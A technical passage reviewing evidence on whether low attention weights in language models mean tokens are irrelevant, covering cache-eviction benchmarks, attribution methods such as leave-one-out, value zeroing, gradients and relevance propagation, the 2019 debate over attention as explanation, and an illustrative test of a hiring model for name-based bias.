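Zhang and colleagues compared these methods, except the one from 2024, on two collections of tests. RULER, the test behind the earlier results for SnapKV and DropKV, consists of artificial tasks, such as finding hidden items in a text of 128,000 tokens. LongBench contains questions about documents, summaries, code and other more natural tasks. These are the average scores over Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B-1M and Mistral-7B-512K:

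| Test | Cache kept | Full cache | SnapKV | CriticalKV | AnDPro | DropKV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | 5% | 87.0 | 78.0 | 78.1 | 80.3 | 83.7 |
| RULER | 10% | 87.0 | 80.6 | 81.2 | 82.8 | 85.1 |
| LongBench | 5% | 45.5 | 40.1 | 40.6 | 40.4 | 41.5 |
| LongBench | 10% | 45.5 | 42.2 | 42.7 | 42.7 | 43.4 |

Selecting 5% of the tokens by attention weight preserved nearly 90% of the full score, and selecting 10% preserved about 93%. This is strong evidence that most low-weight tokens can be dropped for most of these tasks. The weights were also clearly informative. StreamingLLM, which ignores them and keeps only the first few and most recent tokens, averaged 17.7 on RULER with 5% of the cache.

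LongBench is a less demanding test of eviction. StreamingLLM still kept about 70% of the full score there, so models can evidently do many of its tasks without most of the middle of the text.

With 5% of the cache, DropKV, which uses values in its ranking, recovered almost two thirds of SnapKV's loss on RULER and a quarter on LongBench.

High scores after eviction are compatible with the large changes in attention output that Li and colleagues measured. In the middle layers of a model like LLaMA-13B, the attention output is only about 0.3 times as long as the residual vector. A 20% change in that output is therefore about 6% of the residual vector's length, which will often leave the most likely answer unchanged.

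### Where accuracy falls

The averages conceal large differences between tasks. These are some of the LongBench scores for Llama-3.1-8B with 5% of the cache:

| Task | Full cache | SnapKV | DropKV |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions (TriviaQA) | 92.3 | 92.0 | 92.3 |
| Questions that combine several texts (HotpotQA) | 58.2 | 57.0 | 57.3 |
| Questions about research papers (Qasper) | 45.6 | 31.5 | 32.5 |
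| Summaries of government reports | 34.3 | 22.6 | 23.7 |
| Summaries of several news articles | 26.8 | 16.0 | 18.7 |
| Sorting questions by type, from examples (TREC) | 73.5 | 39.0 | 48.5 |

The model could still answer general-knowledge questions and combine facts from several texts, but its summaries lost about a third or more of their score. Taking value vectors into account helped the summaries only a little, so the loss is unlikely to come mainly from underestimating a few tokens with long or unusual value vectors.

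A summary draws on the whole text, so a thousand passages that each matter slightly may together matter a great deal. The selection method may also be at fault, because SnapKV and DropKV score tokens by the attention they receive from the last eight positions in the prompt. The tenth sentence of a summary may need passages that received little attention from those positions. These scores can't separate the two explanations, but keeping more of the cache helps under either one. With 30% of the cache kept, SnapKV reached 30.6 on the government reports, and its LongBench average for this model was 48.9, compared with 49.9 for the full cache.

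Evicting tokens before the model has read the whole prompt makes the problem of later needs much worse. Park and colleagues worked under this condition when they compared ValueDiff with SnapKV, and they also tested a method called FastCAOTE. It multiplies ValueDiff's score, the distance of a token's value from the average value, by $p/(1-p)$, the factor from the single-token removal formula. Comparing the two therefore isolates the effect of the attention weights. The table again gives scores with 2,048 of 8,192 tokens, as a percentage of each model's normal score:

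| Model | Value distance alone (ValueDiff) | Value distance and attention weight (FastCAOTE) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 88.1% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 97.6% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 95.6% | 66.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 91.3% | 75.7% |

Including the weights made the selection worse in all four models. The removal formula is exact for a query whose weights are known, but the method applied weights from past queries to future ones. Park and colleagues found that the 256 most-attended tokens changed considerably between queries. The overlap between two such sets, measured as the tokens in both divided by the tokens in either, was about 0.4, so they shared only about 146 tokens.

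Long chains of reasoning depend on old tokens in the same way. On 100 mathematics problems, Park and colleagues limited the cache to a quarter of the average length of the text. Qwen3.5-9B kept 19% of its normal accuracy when SnapKV chose which tokens to keep and 92% when ValueDiff did. For a reasoning model based on Llama, the figures were 76% and 78%. Past attention is therefore a much worse predictor of which tokens will be needed later in some models than in others.

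Some models do badly with every eviction method tested. When 2,048 of 8,192 tokens were kept, Qwen2.5-7B reached no more than a third of its normal RULER score with any of the ten methods, whether they ranked tokens by attention, keys or values.

### Skipping tokens without deleting them

A model may fail after eviction because later queries needed the evicted tokens, even if the current query did not. Sparse attention separates these two cases because it keeps the whole cache and lets each new query use only some of the tokens, so a token that one query skips remains available to the next. Zhang and colleagues name Quest, SparQ and Loki as methods of this kind.

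For sparse attention, the group removal formula gives the exact change in a head's output at the current step, where $P$ is the total weight the skipped tokens would have received from the current query. As with a single token, the change is at most $2RP$ if no projected value is longer than $R$. Skipping tokens that together hold 1% of the weight can therefore move the output by at most $0.02R$, no matter how many tokens there are or what they contain.

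A limit on each separate weight does not give this assurance. In a long text, a rule that skips every token with a weight below 0.00001 could skip 100,000 tokens with a weight of three millionths each. Their total weight would be 0.3, and skipping them could change the head's output by as much as 0.6$R$. For a single head and query, small weights are a safe reason to ignore a group of tokens only if their sum is also small and the head's output is not much shorter than $R$.

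## Methods for measuring an input's influence

A model computes attention weights whenever it runs, but measuring a token's influence takes extra work. Researchers can change the input or an internal value and run the model again, calculate how sensitive the output is to each token, or split the model's vectors into one part per token and follow those parts through the layers. These methods capture different routes by which a token can affect the output, so the same token can score near zero on one and high on another.

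### Changing the input

The most direct test removes a token, runs the whole model again and compares the outputs. With $f(x)$ for the output of interest, such as the log-probability of the answer, token $j$'s leave-one-out score is

$$\text{LOO}_j = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus j})$$

Leave-one-out scores an input by removing it, running the model again and measuring how much the output changes. Because the model recomputes every value, attention weight and feed-forward output, the score includes the information the input contributes directly, the information it passes on through other tokens, and its effect on where the model attends. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses leave-one-out as the reference for judging methods that need less computation.

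Testing each token takes one extra run of the model, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens needs 1,000 extra runs, and testing every pair of tokens needs 499,500. But the test requires no access to the model's internals, as *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) points out, so an outsider can apply it to a commercial model that reports output probabilities.

"Removing" a token can mean deleting it, replacing it with an "unknown" marker, setting its embedding to zero or stopping all positions from attending to it. Another option is to replace the token with a different word. ReAGent, one of the methods that Huang and Chan (2026) compare in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, uses a second language model to propose replacements that fit the text.

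### Value zeroing

Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023) introduced value zeroing in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*. To find out how much position $i$ draws on token $j$ in one layer, the algorithm first runs the layer normally and stores its output at $i$, written $\tilde{x}_i$. It then sets token $j$'s value vector to zero in every head, keeps all attention weights, and recomputes the rest of the layer, including the residual connections, normalisation and feed-forward sublayer. The score is the cosine distance between the new output and the old one:

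$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\big(\tilde{x}_i,\ \tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}\big)$$

Repeating this for every token and layer gives a map like an attention plot.

Recomputing the feed-forward sublayer can greatly change an input's measured influence. In the earlier example, another token brought 0.5 into the second entry of the vector (10, 0.5), and a feed-forward unit raised that entry to 4.5. Zeroing the token's value gives (10, 0), and the unit then adds nothing. The cosine distance between the two versions is about 0.00125 before the feed-forward sublayer and 0.088 after it, about 70 times as large.

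The main evaluation used English sentences in which one word determines the correct form of another. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", the experimenters hid "do", and BERT had to choose between "do" and "does". The plural subject "pictures" requires "do". BERT chose correctly in 96% of such sentences, so a good score should attribute a large share of the influence at the hidden position to the deciding word.

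Raw attention identified the deciding word less well than random scores did. Random scores give every token an equal share on average, so the deciding word received less than an equal share of the attention. Multiplying the attention weights by the lengths of the projected values improved the result considerably, and value zeroing did better than the other layer-by-layer methods based on attention. The comparison used one attention map per layer, so a single head may still have attended strongly to the deciding word.

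Mohebbi and colleagues also replaced each word with an "unknown" marker and recorded how far the probability of the correct answer fell. They combined each method's scores across layers by rollout, which multiplies the maps of successive layers, and computed the rank correlation with these falls:

| Method | BERT as published | BERT trained further on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.10 | −0.07 |
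| Weights times value lengths | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Value zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Value zeroing had the highest correlation, but at 0.31 it is still weak. Part of the problem may be the rollout step, which reduces each layer to a table of single numbers. Value zeroing also leaves the keys and queries unchanged, so it does not measure how a token affects where the model attends.

The method extends easily to groups of tokens. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) applied it to speech models, where a spoken word averages about 19 tokens. The study zeroed the values of all a word's tokens at once, because testing the tokens separately could miss their joint effect.

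### Blocking attention

A researcher can test whether the output depends on direct attention from position $i$ to token $j$ by setting the score $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity in chosen layers. The weight becomes 0 and softmax rescales the others, so this blocking is removal with renormalisation, applied only to chosen pairs of positions. Each set of blocked pairs requires one run.

Blocking attention between chosen positions helps trace how information moves through a model. Geva and colleagues used this method to find the layers in which the last position of a prompt collects information about the subject. If blocking attention to a token doesn't change the output, this shows only that the model could do without the blocked connections, since the token's content may still arrive through other tokens or in an unblocked layer. Blocking every other position from attending to the token in all layers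 prevents both, but the token can still have an effect at its own position.

When removing a token rescales the other weights, as it does here, the result is hard to interpret if the token had a large weight. For example, blocking an attention sink that holds 0.95 of the weight multiplies every other weight in the head by 20, so a large change in the output is weak evidence about the sink's content.

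### Activation patching

In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on the original text and on an altered version, replaces a chosen internal vector in one run with one from the other, and measures the change in the output. The rest of the model runs as usual, so the measured change includes both the vector's direct effect and its effects through later layers.

Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024), in *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?*, patched value vectors in BERT and GPT-2. They gave the models short biographies containing two to six words that reveal a person's gender, such as "actor" and "he", and had them predict a later pronoun. In an altered version, all these words indicated the opposite gender. They copied one token's value vector from the altered run into the original run, one layer at a time, and measured how much the probability of the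 correct pronoun fell.

BERT relied mainly on the first revealing word and GPT-2 on the last. Value zeroing gave the same pattern, while attention weights and rollout showed no clear preference. But a low patching score for the middle words doesn't mean the models couldn't use them. Each revealing word was enough to determine the pronoun, and when the experimenters patched one, the others still indicated the original gender.

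Patching usually needs a separate run for each vector, so it is slow for long texts. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) reports that activation patching took 5,371 seconds on a set of questions about passages, compared with 129 seconds for the paper's approximate method. Patching also requires a suitable altered text, preferably with the same number of tokens, so that positions in the two runs correspond.

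### Gradients and saturation

A gradient gives the rate at which the output changes when each entry of the input changes slightly. Gradient times input multiplies this rate by the token's embedding:

$$G_j = \nabla_{x_j} f \cdot x_j$$

One forward pass and one backward pass are enough to score every token. For small changes to an embedding, the gradient accounts for every path from that embedding to the output, including the effects on queries and keys. If the model were linear, $G_j$ would equal the exact effect of setting the embedding to zero.

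Real models are not linear, and a gradient can be zero where the model depends heavily on an input. For example, a function might output $x$ when $x$ is at most 1, and 1 when $x$ is larger. At $x = 2$, a small change has no effect, so the gradient and gradient times input are both 0, but setting $x$ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. This problem, called saturation, also occurs in softmax when one token has nearly all the weight.

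Integrated gradients avoids the problem in this example by averaging the gradient over a path from a baseline $b$ to the actual input:

$$\text{IG}_j = (x_j - b_j)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla_{x_j} f\big(b + t(x-b)\big)\,dt$$

With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives 1, the full effect of removing the input. In general, the scores of all inputs add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output.

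A computer approximates the integral with a number of steps, each of which needs its own gradient. Huang and Chan measured the average time needed to score a film review with Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | Seconds per review |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.31 |
| Gradient times input | 0.63 |
| Integrated gradients, 16 steps | 6.45 |
| ReAGent | 17.50 |
| Value zeroing | 45.20 |

Integrated gradients scores depend on the chosen baseline, such as a zero vector or a sequence of mask tokens. The path from the baseline to the input also passes through mixtures of baseline and word embeddings that no actual text produces. A low score can therefore reflect the model's behavior on inputs it never receives in use.

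### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score of the answer and passes it back through the network. At a linear step, each input receives a share in proportion to what it supplied. If an output of 10 consists of 8 from one input and 2 from another, the first gets 80% of the credit. The general rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}}\,R_j$$

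where $R_j$ is the credit that unit $j$ has received and $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from $i$ to $j$. Like a plain gradient, LRP needs only one forward and one backward pass.

Attention complicates layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) because it multiplies a weight by a value, and both depend on the input. A version called CP-LRP treats the weights as fixed and gives all the credit to the values, so it misses any influence the input has through the weights. AttnLRP gives half the credit to the values and passes the other half back through softmax to the queries and keys, so in principle it includes that influence.

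You and colleagues show that equal splitting makes an input's credit depend on how the programmer ordered the calculation. For the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, the credits are 6, 6 and 12 if a program first multiplies 2 by 3, but 12, 6 and 6 if it first multiplies 3 by 4. The leave-one-out score does not depend on the order, because setting any one of the numbers to zero lowers the output by 24 in both cases.

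They then tested how well several methods match leave-one-out in BERT, which had to judge whether short film reviews (SST) and longer ones (IMDb) were positive. The table gives average correlations:

| Method | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

CP-LRP did better than AttnLRP on the short reviews, even though it ignores the queries and keys. You et al. attribute this to AttnLRP treating softmax as nearly linear, an approximation that fails when removing a token substantially changes the attention weights. Most of the improvement came from middle and late layers. A method that covers more routes of influence can evidently be less accurate if it approximates one of them badly.

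### Decompositions carried through the layers

Decomposition methods divide each vector into one part per token. The simplest versions start from the exact split of the attention block that Kobayashi and colleagues used for the context-mixing ratio, then combine the layers by rollout. GlobEnc, which Modarressi and colleagues published in 2022, uses the lengths of the parts and includes the effect of the layer's second normalisation, but leaves out the feed-forward network.

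Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, changed how the parts become scores. Their method, ALTI, measures how close each part $T_{ij}$ lies to the whole output $y_i$, using the sum of absolute differences between entries:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_{ij}\|_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_{ik}\|_1\big)}$$

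ALTI thus takes direction into account, and a few extreme entries affect it less than they affect ordinary length. To compare methods, Ferrando and colleagues removed the highest-scoring tokens from short film reviews and measured the average fall in the probability of BERT's answer. The fall was 0.074 with attention rollout, 0.174 with GlobEnc, 0.223 with a version of integrated gradients and 0.317 with ALTI.

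A token can contribute to the output even if ALTI gives it a score of 0. For example, if the output (4, 0) is the sum of (4, 3) and (0, −3), the second part is so far from the output that ALTI gives it 0 and the first part 100%. Yet without the second part, the output would be (4, 3). ALTI also ignores the classifier that produces the answer, so its scores are the same for every possible answer. A later version, ALTI-Logit, measures contributions to a particular prediction, but it assigns the contribution of feed-forward sublayers to the predicting position instead of tracing it back to the input.

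DecompX (Modarressi et al., 2023) keeps a separate vector for every input token at every position, rather than reducing each layer to a table of numbers. It carries these vectors through the whole network, using a linear approximation of the feed-forward activation, and then through the classifier. Its main drawback is the number of vectors it must track, which reaches a million per layer for a text of 1,000 tokens. *DePass* (2025) applies a similar idea to text generators and converts the final vectors into contributions to the score of a chosen answer.

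*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) describes a method that produces a graph instead of a list of scores. The method starts at the predicting position and works backwards, keeping only the connections that contribute most to each vector. The graph can show information passing through an intermediate token, which a single score per token would hide. *The Same But Different* (2024), which applied it to multilingual models, notes that the method needs no altered version of the text but tends to find larger and more generic sets of components than patching does.

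All these decompositions treat the attention weights as fixed, so they give a token no credit for changing them.

### Comparisons on language models

Jantsch and colleagues compared attention weights, gradient methods and decompositions on Llama-3.1-8B. They set the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens to zero and measured the probability of the right answer, then measured it again keeping only those tokens. The scores below combine the two tests, and higher is better. Their own method, target propagation, works backwards from the answer and divides credit among values, queries and keys.

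| Method | Recalling facts | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Attention, last layer | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Attention, mean | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Attention rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Gradient times input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Information flow routes | −4.3 | 12.4 | −0.5 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
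| Target propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Plain attention, averaged over the model, did surprisingly well on all three tasks. It beat information flow routes, DePass and both gradient methods, and only target propagation did clearly better. But some of the conditions favoured it. The experimenters left special tokens out of the ranking for facts, and in the other two tasks they ranked only words inside the passage or review, so an attention sink at the start of the prompt couldn't rank first. Rollout did much worse than the attention weights it starts from, which fits its known bias towards early tokens.

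Huang and Chan found something similar in Llama-3.1-70B. They randomly zeroed token embeddings, with probabilities that depended on each token's score, and measured how much the next-token distribution changed. The first column of the table measures how well the scores identify tokens that are sufficient for the original output, and the second measures how well they identify tokens whose loss changes it. Grad-ELLM, their own method, combines gradients and attention.

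| Method | Keeping high-scoring tokens | Removing high-scoring tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.510 | 0.377 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.619 | 0.416 |
| Gradient times input | 0.595 | 0.372 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.601 | 0.366 |
| Value zeroing | 0.593 | 0.378 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.593 | 0.420 |

In the removal test, gradient times input, integrated gradients and value zeroing did no better than random scores, while attention came close to the best result. But when Huang and Chan froze the attention weights of two smaller models, so that only the tokens' content could change the output, several other methods consistently beat attention.

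The results of such tests depend on how much of the text each method removes. In an earlier version of this test, each method's scores determined how many tokens it kept. Random scores kept 80 tokens of a review on average and value zeroing kept 8, so random scores appeared four times as good at preserving the output. Huang and Chan corrected this by making every method keep the same expected number of tokens.

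A comparison against known answers gave a different ranking. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) used sentences in which the subject determines whether a verb is singular or plural, and checked whether the subject was among each method's two highest-scoring tokens. In Llama-3.2-3B, it was in 88.5% of cases for AttnLRP, 74.7% for LRP with fixed weights, 61.4% for ALTI-Logit and 37.7% for gradient times input. In GPT2-XL, ALTI-Logit led with 88.5%, and AttnLRP reached 77.9%. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the order depended on the model family.

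*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined 60 cases in which language models gave wrong answers to realistic test questions. Two relevance propagation methods, AttnLRP and CP-LRP, performed about equally well, and plain gradients were less faithful. Relevance propagation is therefore a reasonable way to find inputs that may matter, but no method has outperformed the others consistently enough for its low scores to prove that an input is irrelevant.

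All these tests also focus on the tokens with the highest scores, whereas a claim of irrelevance concerns the lowest. Jantsch and colleagues covered the full range, although for heads rather than tokens, by comparing target propagation with exact activation patching on all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B. The rank correlation was 0.905 among the heads with a real effect but only 0.39 over all heads, because about 900 had negligible effects and their order was mostly noise. A method that takes little compute can therefore find the important components without ranking the rest meaningfully.

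### Why a test can miss an effect

Zeroing an embedding or deleting a word gives a model input unlike its training text. The output may change because the input is strange, even if the model did not use the missing word. This usually makes a token look more important than it is, which is the safer error when claiming irrelevance. But if the damaged text already pushes the model towards a default answer, removing one more word may change nothing and make that word look less important than it is.

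A natural replacement avoids this problem but can leave the property that matters unchanged. In the sentence about Martha, replacing "pictures" with "photos" leaves "do" as the right verb, so an experimenter who tried only that replacement would conclude that the word was irrelevant. Replacing "pictures" with "picture" changes the right verb to "does". Together, the two tests show that the model uses the word's number but doesn't need this exact word.

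Redundant inputs can all look dispensable when tested separately. Suppose the output is $x_1 + x_2$, capped at 1, and both inputs are 1. Removing either input leaves the output at 1, and removing both lowers it to 0. Gradient times input gives each input a score of 0. Integrated gradients, with a baseline of 0, gives each a score of 0.5 and so detects the dependence. The biographies with up to six gendered words are a realistic example.

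Components inside the model can also take over for one another, as other heads in GPT-2 did when Wang, Variengien and colleagues switched off the Name Mover heads. Blocking one route from a token can therefore leave the output unchanged even if the model normally uses that route. An experimenter can test whether it does by blocking the route while holding the later heads at their original outputs. To test whether the input matters, it is simpler to change the input itself, since every route then starts from the new text.

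### Testing a claim of irrelevance

Suppose a language model reads a job application and answers "interview" or "reject". The applicant's name never gets an attention weight above 0.002, and the employer wants to claim that the name was irrelevant. The following procedure, illustrated with invented numbers, can support or refute that claim.

The employer should first choose which output to measure. The score of "interview" minus the score of "reject" is a better measure than the answer itself, which changes only when the other answer's score becomes higher. Suppose this difference is 1.39 for the original application, which corresponds to an 80% probability of "interview" if these are the only two answers.

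Next, the employer replaces the name wherever it occurs and runs the whole model again. Because one replacement is not enough, the employer repeats this with 60 names drawn at random from a long list that covers both genders and many origins. Each version has to read like a normal application. The employer also tests other details that carry the same information, first separately and then as a group. Finally, the employer makes a change that should matter, such as reducing the work experience, to check that the test can detect an effect.

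| Change | Versions tried | Largest shift in the score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 60 | 0.08 |
| Pronouns in a reference letter | 2 | 0.05 |
| "Women's chess club" becomes "chess club" | 1 | 0.07 |
| All three together | 60 | 0.61 |
| Eight years of experience become one | 1 | 3.20 |

Changing only the applicant's name moves the probability of an interview by little more than one percentage point, but changing all three details can lower it from 80% to 68%. The model therefore responds to what the details have in common, probably the applicant's gender, although each detail seems to matter little when changed alone. It would be wrong to conclude from the name's small effect that gender was irrelevant.

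The employer must also state what the test could have missed. If more than 5% of the names on the list shifted the score difference by more than 0.08, a random sample of 60 would have a more than 95% chance of including at least one of them. The results therefore support the claim that changing the name alone shifts the score difference in this application by no more than 0.08 for at least 95% of the names on the list. They don't exclude a larger effect for a few rare names, or for names combined with details that the employer left unchanged.

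Testing a claim about the model's general behavior requires many applications. Suppose the employer swaps a man's name for a woman's in 400 of them, and the average shift is 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error is 0.5/√400, or 0.025, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.06. The test could have missed an average effect of up to 0.06 in favor of women or 0.04 in favor of men. But with a standard deviation of 0.5, the name clearly matters in some applications, and the employer should report those shifts along with the average.

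## What experiments say about attention as explanation

In 2019, three groups of researchers tested whether attention weights explain a model's answers. Most of their models were not Transformers but text classifiers with a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector $h_t$ at every word. A single attention step then mixes these vectors, and the classifier reads its answer from the sum:

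$$h = \sum_t a_t h_t$$

Each word has only one weight and no residual connection bypasses the sum, so attention had a better chance of explaining the answer here than in a Transformer with hundreds of heads. But each $h_t$ can hold information from the whole text before the attention step.

### Correlations and alternative weights

Jain and Wallace (2019) argue in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain an answer, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to a different answer.

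For the first condition, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient (with the weights held fixed) and by leave-one-out score. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.40 means that the rankings agree on 70% of pairs, and a τ of 0.08 means 54%, barely better than chance. They also tested a simpler model in which each $h_t$ depends on one word only. The ranges cover the two classes of texts:

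| Task | Gradient, LSTM | Gradient, one word per vector | Leave-one-out, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of short film reviews | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Questions that need two facts | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

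Both models use the same attention step, but the weights agree much better with the gradients when each vector represents a single word than when an LSTM mixes information across words. Jain and Wallace suspected that the LSTM caused the weaker agreement, because the attention weights then apply to vectors that may depend on every word, while a plot shows them on single words.

These correlations are weaker evidence about low weights than they seem. Kendall's τ counts every pair equally, and in a long text most pairs consist of two low-weight words. If ten words in a film review of 179 words have high weights, 89% of the pairs contain none of them. A low τ may therefore reflect only noise in the order of the unimportant words. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this and added that the methods might still agree on the top few words. They also noted that gradients and leave-one-out scores generally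 agreed with each other much better than either did with attention, so noise alone is an unlikely cause. Still, a weak correlation over a whole text doesn't show which low-weight words, if any, had a large influence.

To test the second condition, they kept the vectors $h_t$ and changed the weights. In one negative film review, the model's largest weight was on "waste". Weights that favoured "was" instead gave the same prediction, and 100 random shuffles of the weights changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then used an automated search to find weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed a classifier's output by at most 0.01. For many texts, the difference between the two sets of weights was close to the maximum possible. Hospital records of patients with diabetes were an exception, because a few words decide those cases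 and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

This experiment is mainly evidence about high weights. It shows that a large weight can often be moved to another word without changing the model's answer. The same result would occur if the vectors being averaged were nearly identical, because any weights that sum to 1 would then give nearly the same average. In that case, a low weight on a word would be almost no evidence about its relevance, because the word's information would be present at every position.

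### Erasing weights until the answer changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked the narrower question of whether the weights correctly rank the vectors that enter the attention step, whatever those vectors contain. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and ran the classifier again. Their models sorted questions by topic and predicted review ratings, choosing among five or ten possible answers.

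The first experiment compared erasing the item with the highest attention weight to erasing a random other item. Erasing the top item nearly always changed the output more. Where the random item mattered more, the difference in effect was usually close to zero and the two weights were nearly equal. This is evidence that attention weights, including low ones, indicate how much an input matters. But in 84% to 90% of cases neither erasure changed the model's chosen answer, even in models that typically attended to ten or fewer sentences.

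In their literature review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) write that removing low-attention tokens sometimes caused catastrophic failures in Serrano and Smith's experiments. The tests of single items do not support that description.

Serrano and Smith then erased items one after another, from the highest weight down, until the answer changed. They repeated this with the items ordered by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In every model with an encoder (the part that mixes words before attention), the gradient order required fewer erasures than the attention order at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. In models that attended to hundreds of words, the answer often didn't change until they had erased many of the items with small weights too.

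Serrano and Smith's experiment is the 2019 result most relevant to low weights. They erased the largest attention weights, found that the model's decision often stayed the same, and concluded that the high-weight items were often not the reason for it. However, erasing the large weights enlarges the small ones, because the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to one. If many positions carry the same evidence, the enlarged weights can preserve an answer that the large weights produced in the normal run. The experiment shows that the low-weight vectors held enough information to support the answer, but not that the model relied on them while their weights were low.

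The encoder again made a large difference. Models without an encoder needed far fewer erasures, and ranking items by attention weight worked about as well for them as ranking by gradient, or better. Models whose encoder mixed only neighbouring words fell in between. Ranking by the product of weight and gradient was still often more efficient than ranking by weight alone.

### Whether an explanation must be the only one

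Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but disputed the experiment with alternative weights. A model computes its attention weights using parameters learned with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights by hand, separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce the replacements. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers an explanation, not the only possible one, so the weights a model used are not a false explanation just because other weights would have led to the same answer.

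"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether the tasks needed attention at all by forcing an LSTM to give every word the same weight. On one set of news articles, the score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so a good result there does not depend on the learned weights. The paper excluded such datasets from its later experiments.

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an adversarial LSTM to reproduce another LSTM's outputs while using attention weights as different as possible. On long film reviews, its outputs differed from the original's by 0.014 on average, while its attention weights differed by 0.405, on a scale with a maximum of about 0.69. A trained model can therefore give nearly the same answers with quite different weights, though not usually with weights as extreme as those Jain and Wallace found. Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that this should give pause to anyone looking to the weights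 for the one true explanation of a decision.

Their last test asked whether the weights mark words that are useful in themselves. They gave the weights to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation and trained it on the same task. The scores combine precision and recall, with 1 as a perfect result:

| Data | LSTM, own weights | LSTM, equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, LSTM's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
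|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes records | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia records | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Short film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Long film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights beat equal weights on all four data sets, while the adversary's weights did much worse than equal weights on film reviews. On the anemia records, which contain a few telling words, the adversary's weights stayed closer to the originals. Ordinary training thus produces weights that carry information about words. Some of the benefit comes from giving unhelpful words less weight, so low weights are informative on average. But the test measures how useful the words are to a different network over a whole data set. A particular low-weight word may still have influenced the LSTM through the vectors of its neighbours.

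### The case for other methods

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone would use attention to explain predictions. Usually the goal is to find the inputs that mattered for a prediction, and the user is a developer who needs a faithful answer. Gradients, relevance propagation and word removal address that goal directly because they follow the computation from the input to the output, while an attention weight describes one point along the way. Researchers were already judging attention by its agreement with gradients, so they could have used the gradients instead, which often requires just one extra backward pass.

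The argument is a sound reason to measure the whole path, but it doesn't guarantee that a given method measures it well. In the later tests by Jantsch and colleagues, for example, averaged attention weights did better than both gradient methods. *Order in the Court* (2021) compared explanation methods and showed that they often disagree with one another. A low correlation between attention and gradients is therefore evidence that at least one of them is wrong, but it doesn't establish which.

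Bastings and Filippova also collected results that limit what the LSTM experiments mean for other models. One study found that the vectors an LSTM produces for a text are very similar to each other, which would explain why Jain and Wallace could change the weights so much with little effect on the output. Another found that random weights hardly affect text classification, whereas equal weights make machine translation much worse. In a Transformer, attention is the only operation that moves information between positions, so replacing its weights may do more harm than it did in those classifiers. A Transformer also has residual connections and many layers and heads, which give a low-weight token more routes to the output. The 2019 figures therefore don't show whether a low weight is a better or worse sign of irrelevance in a Transformer.

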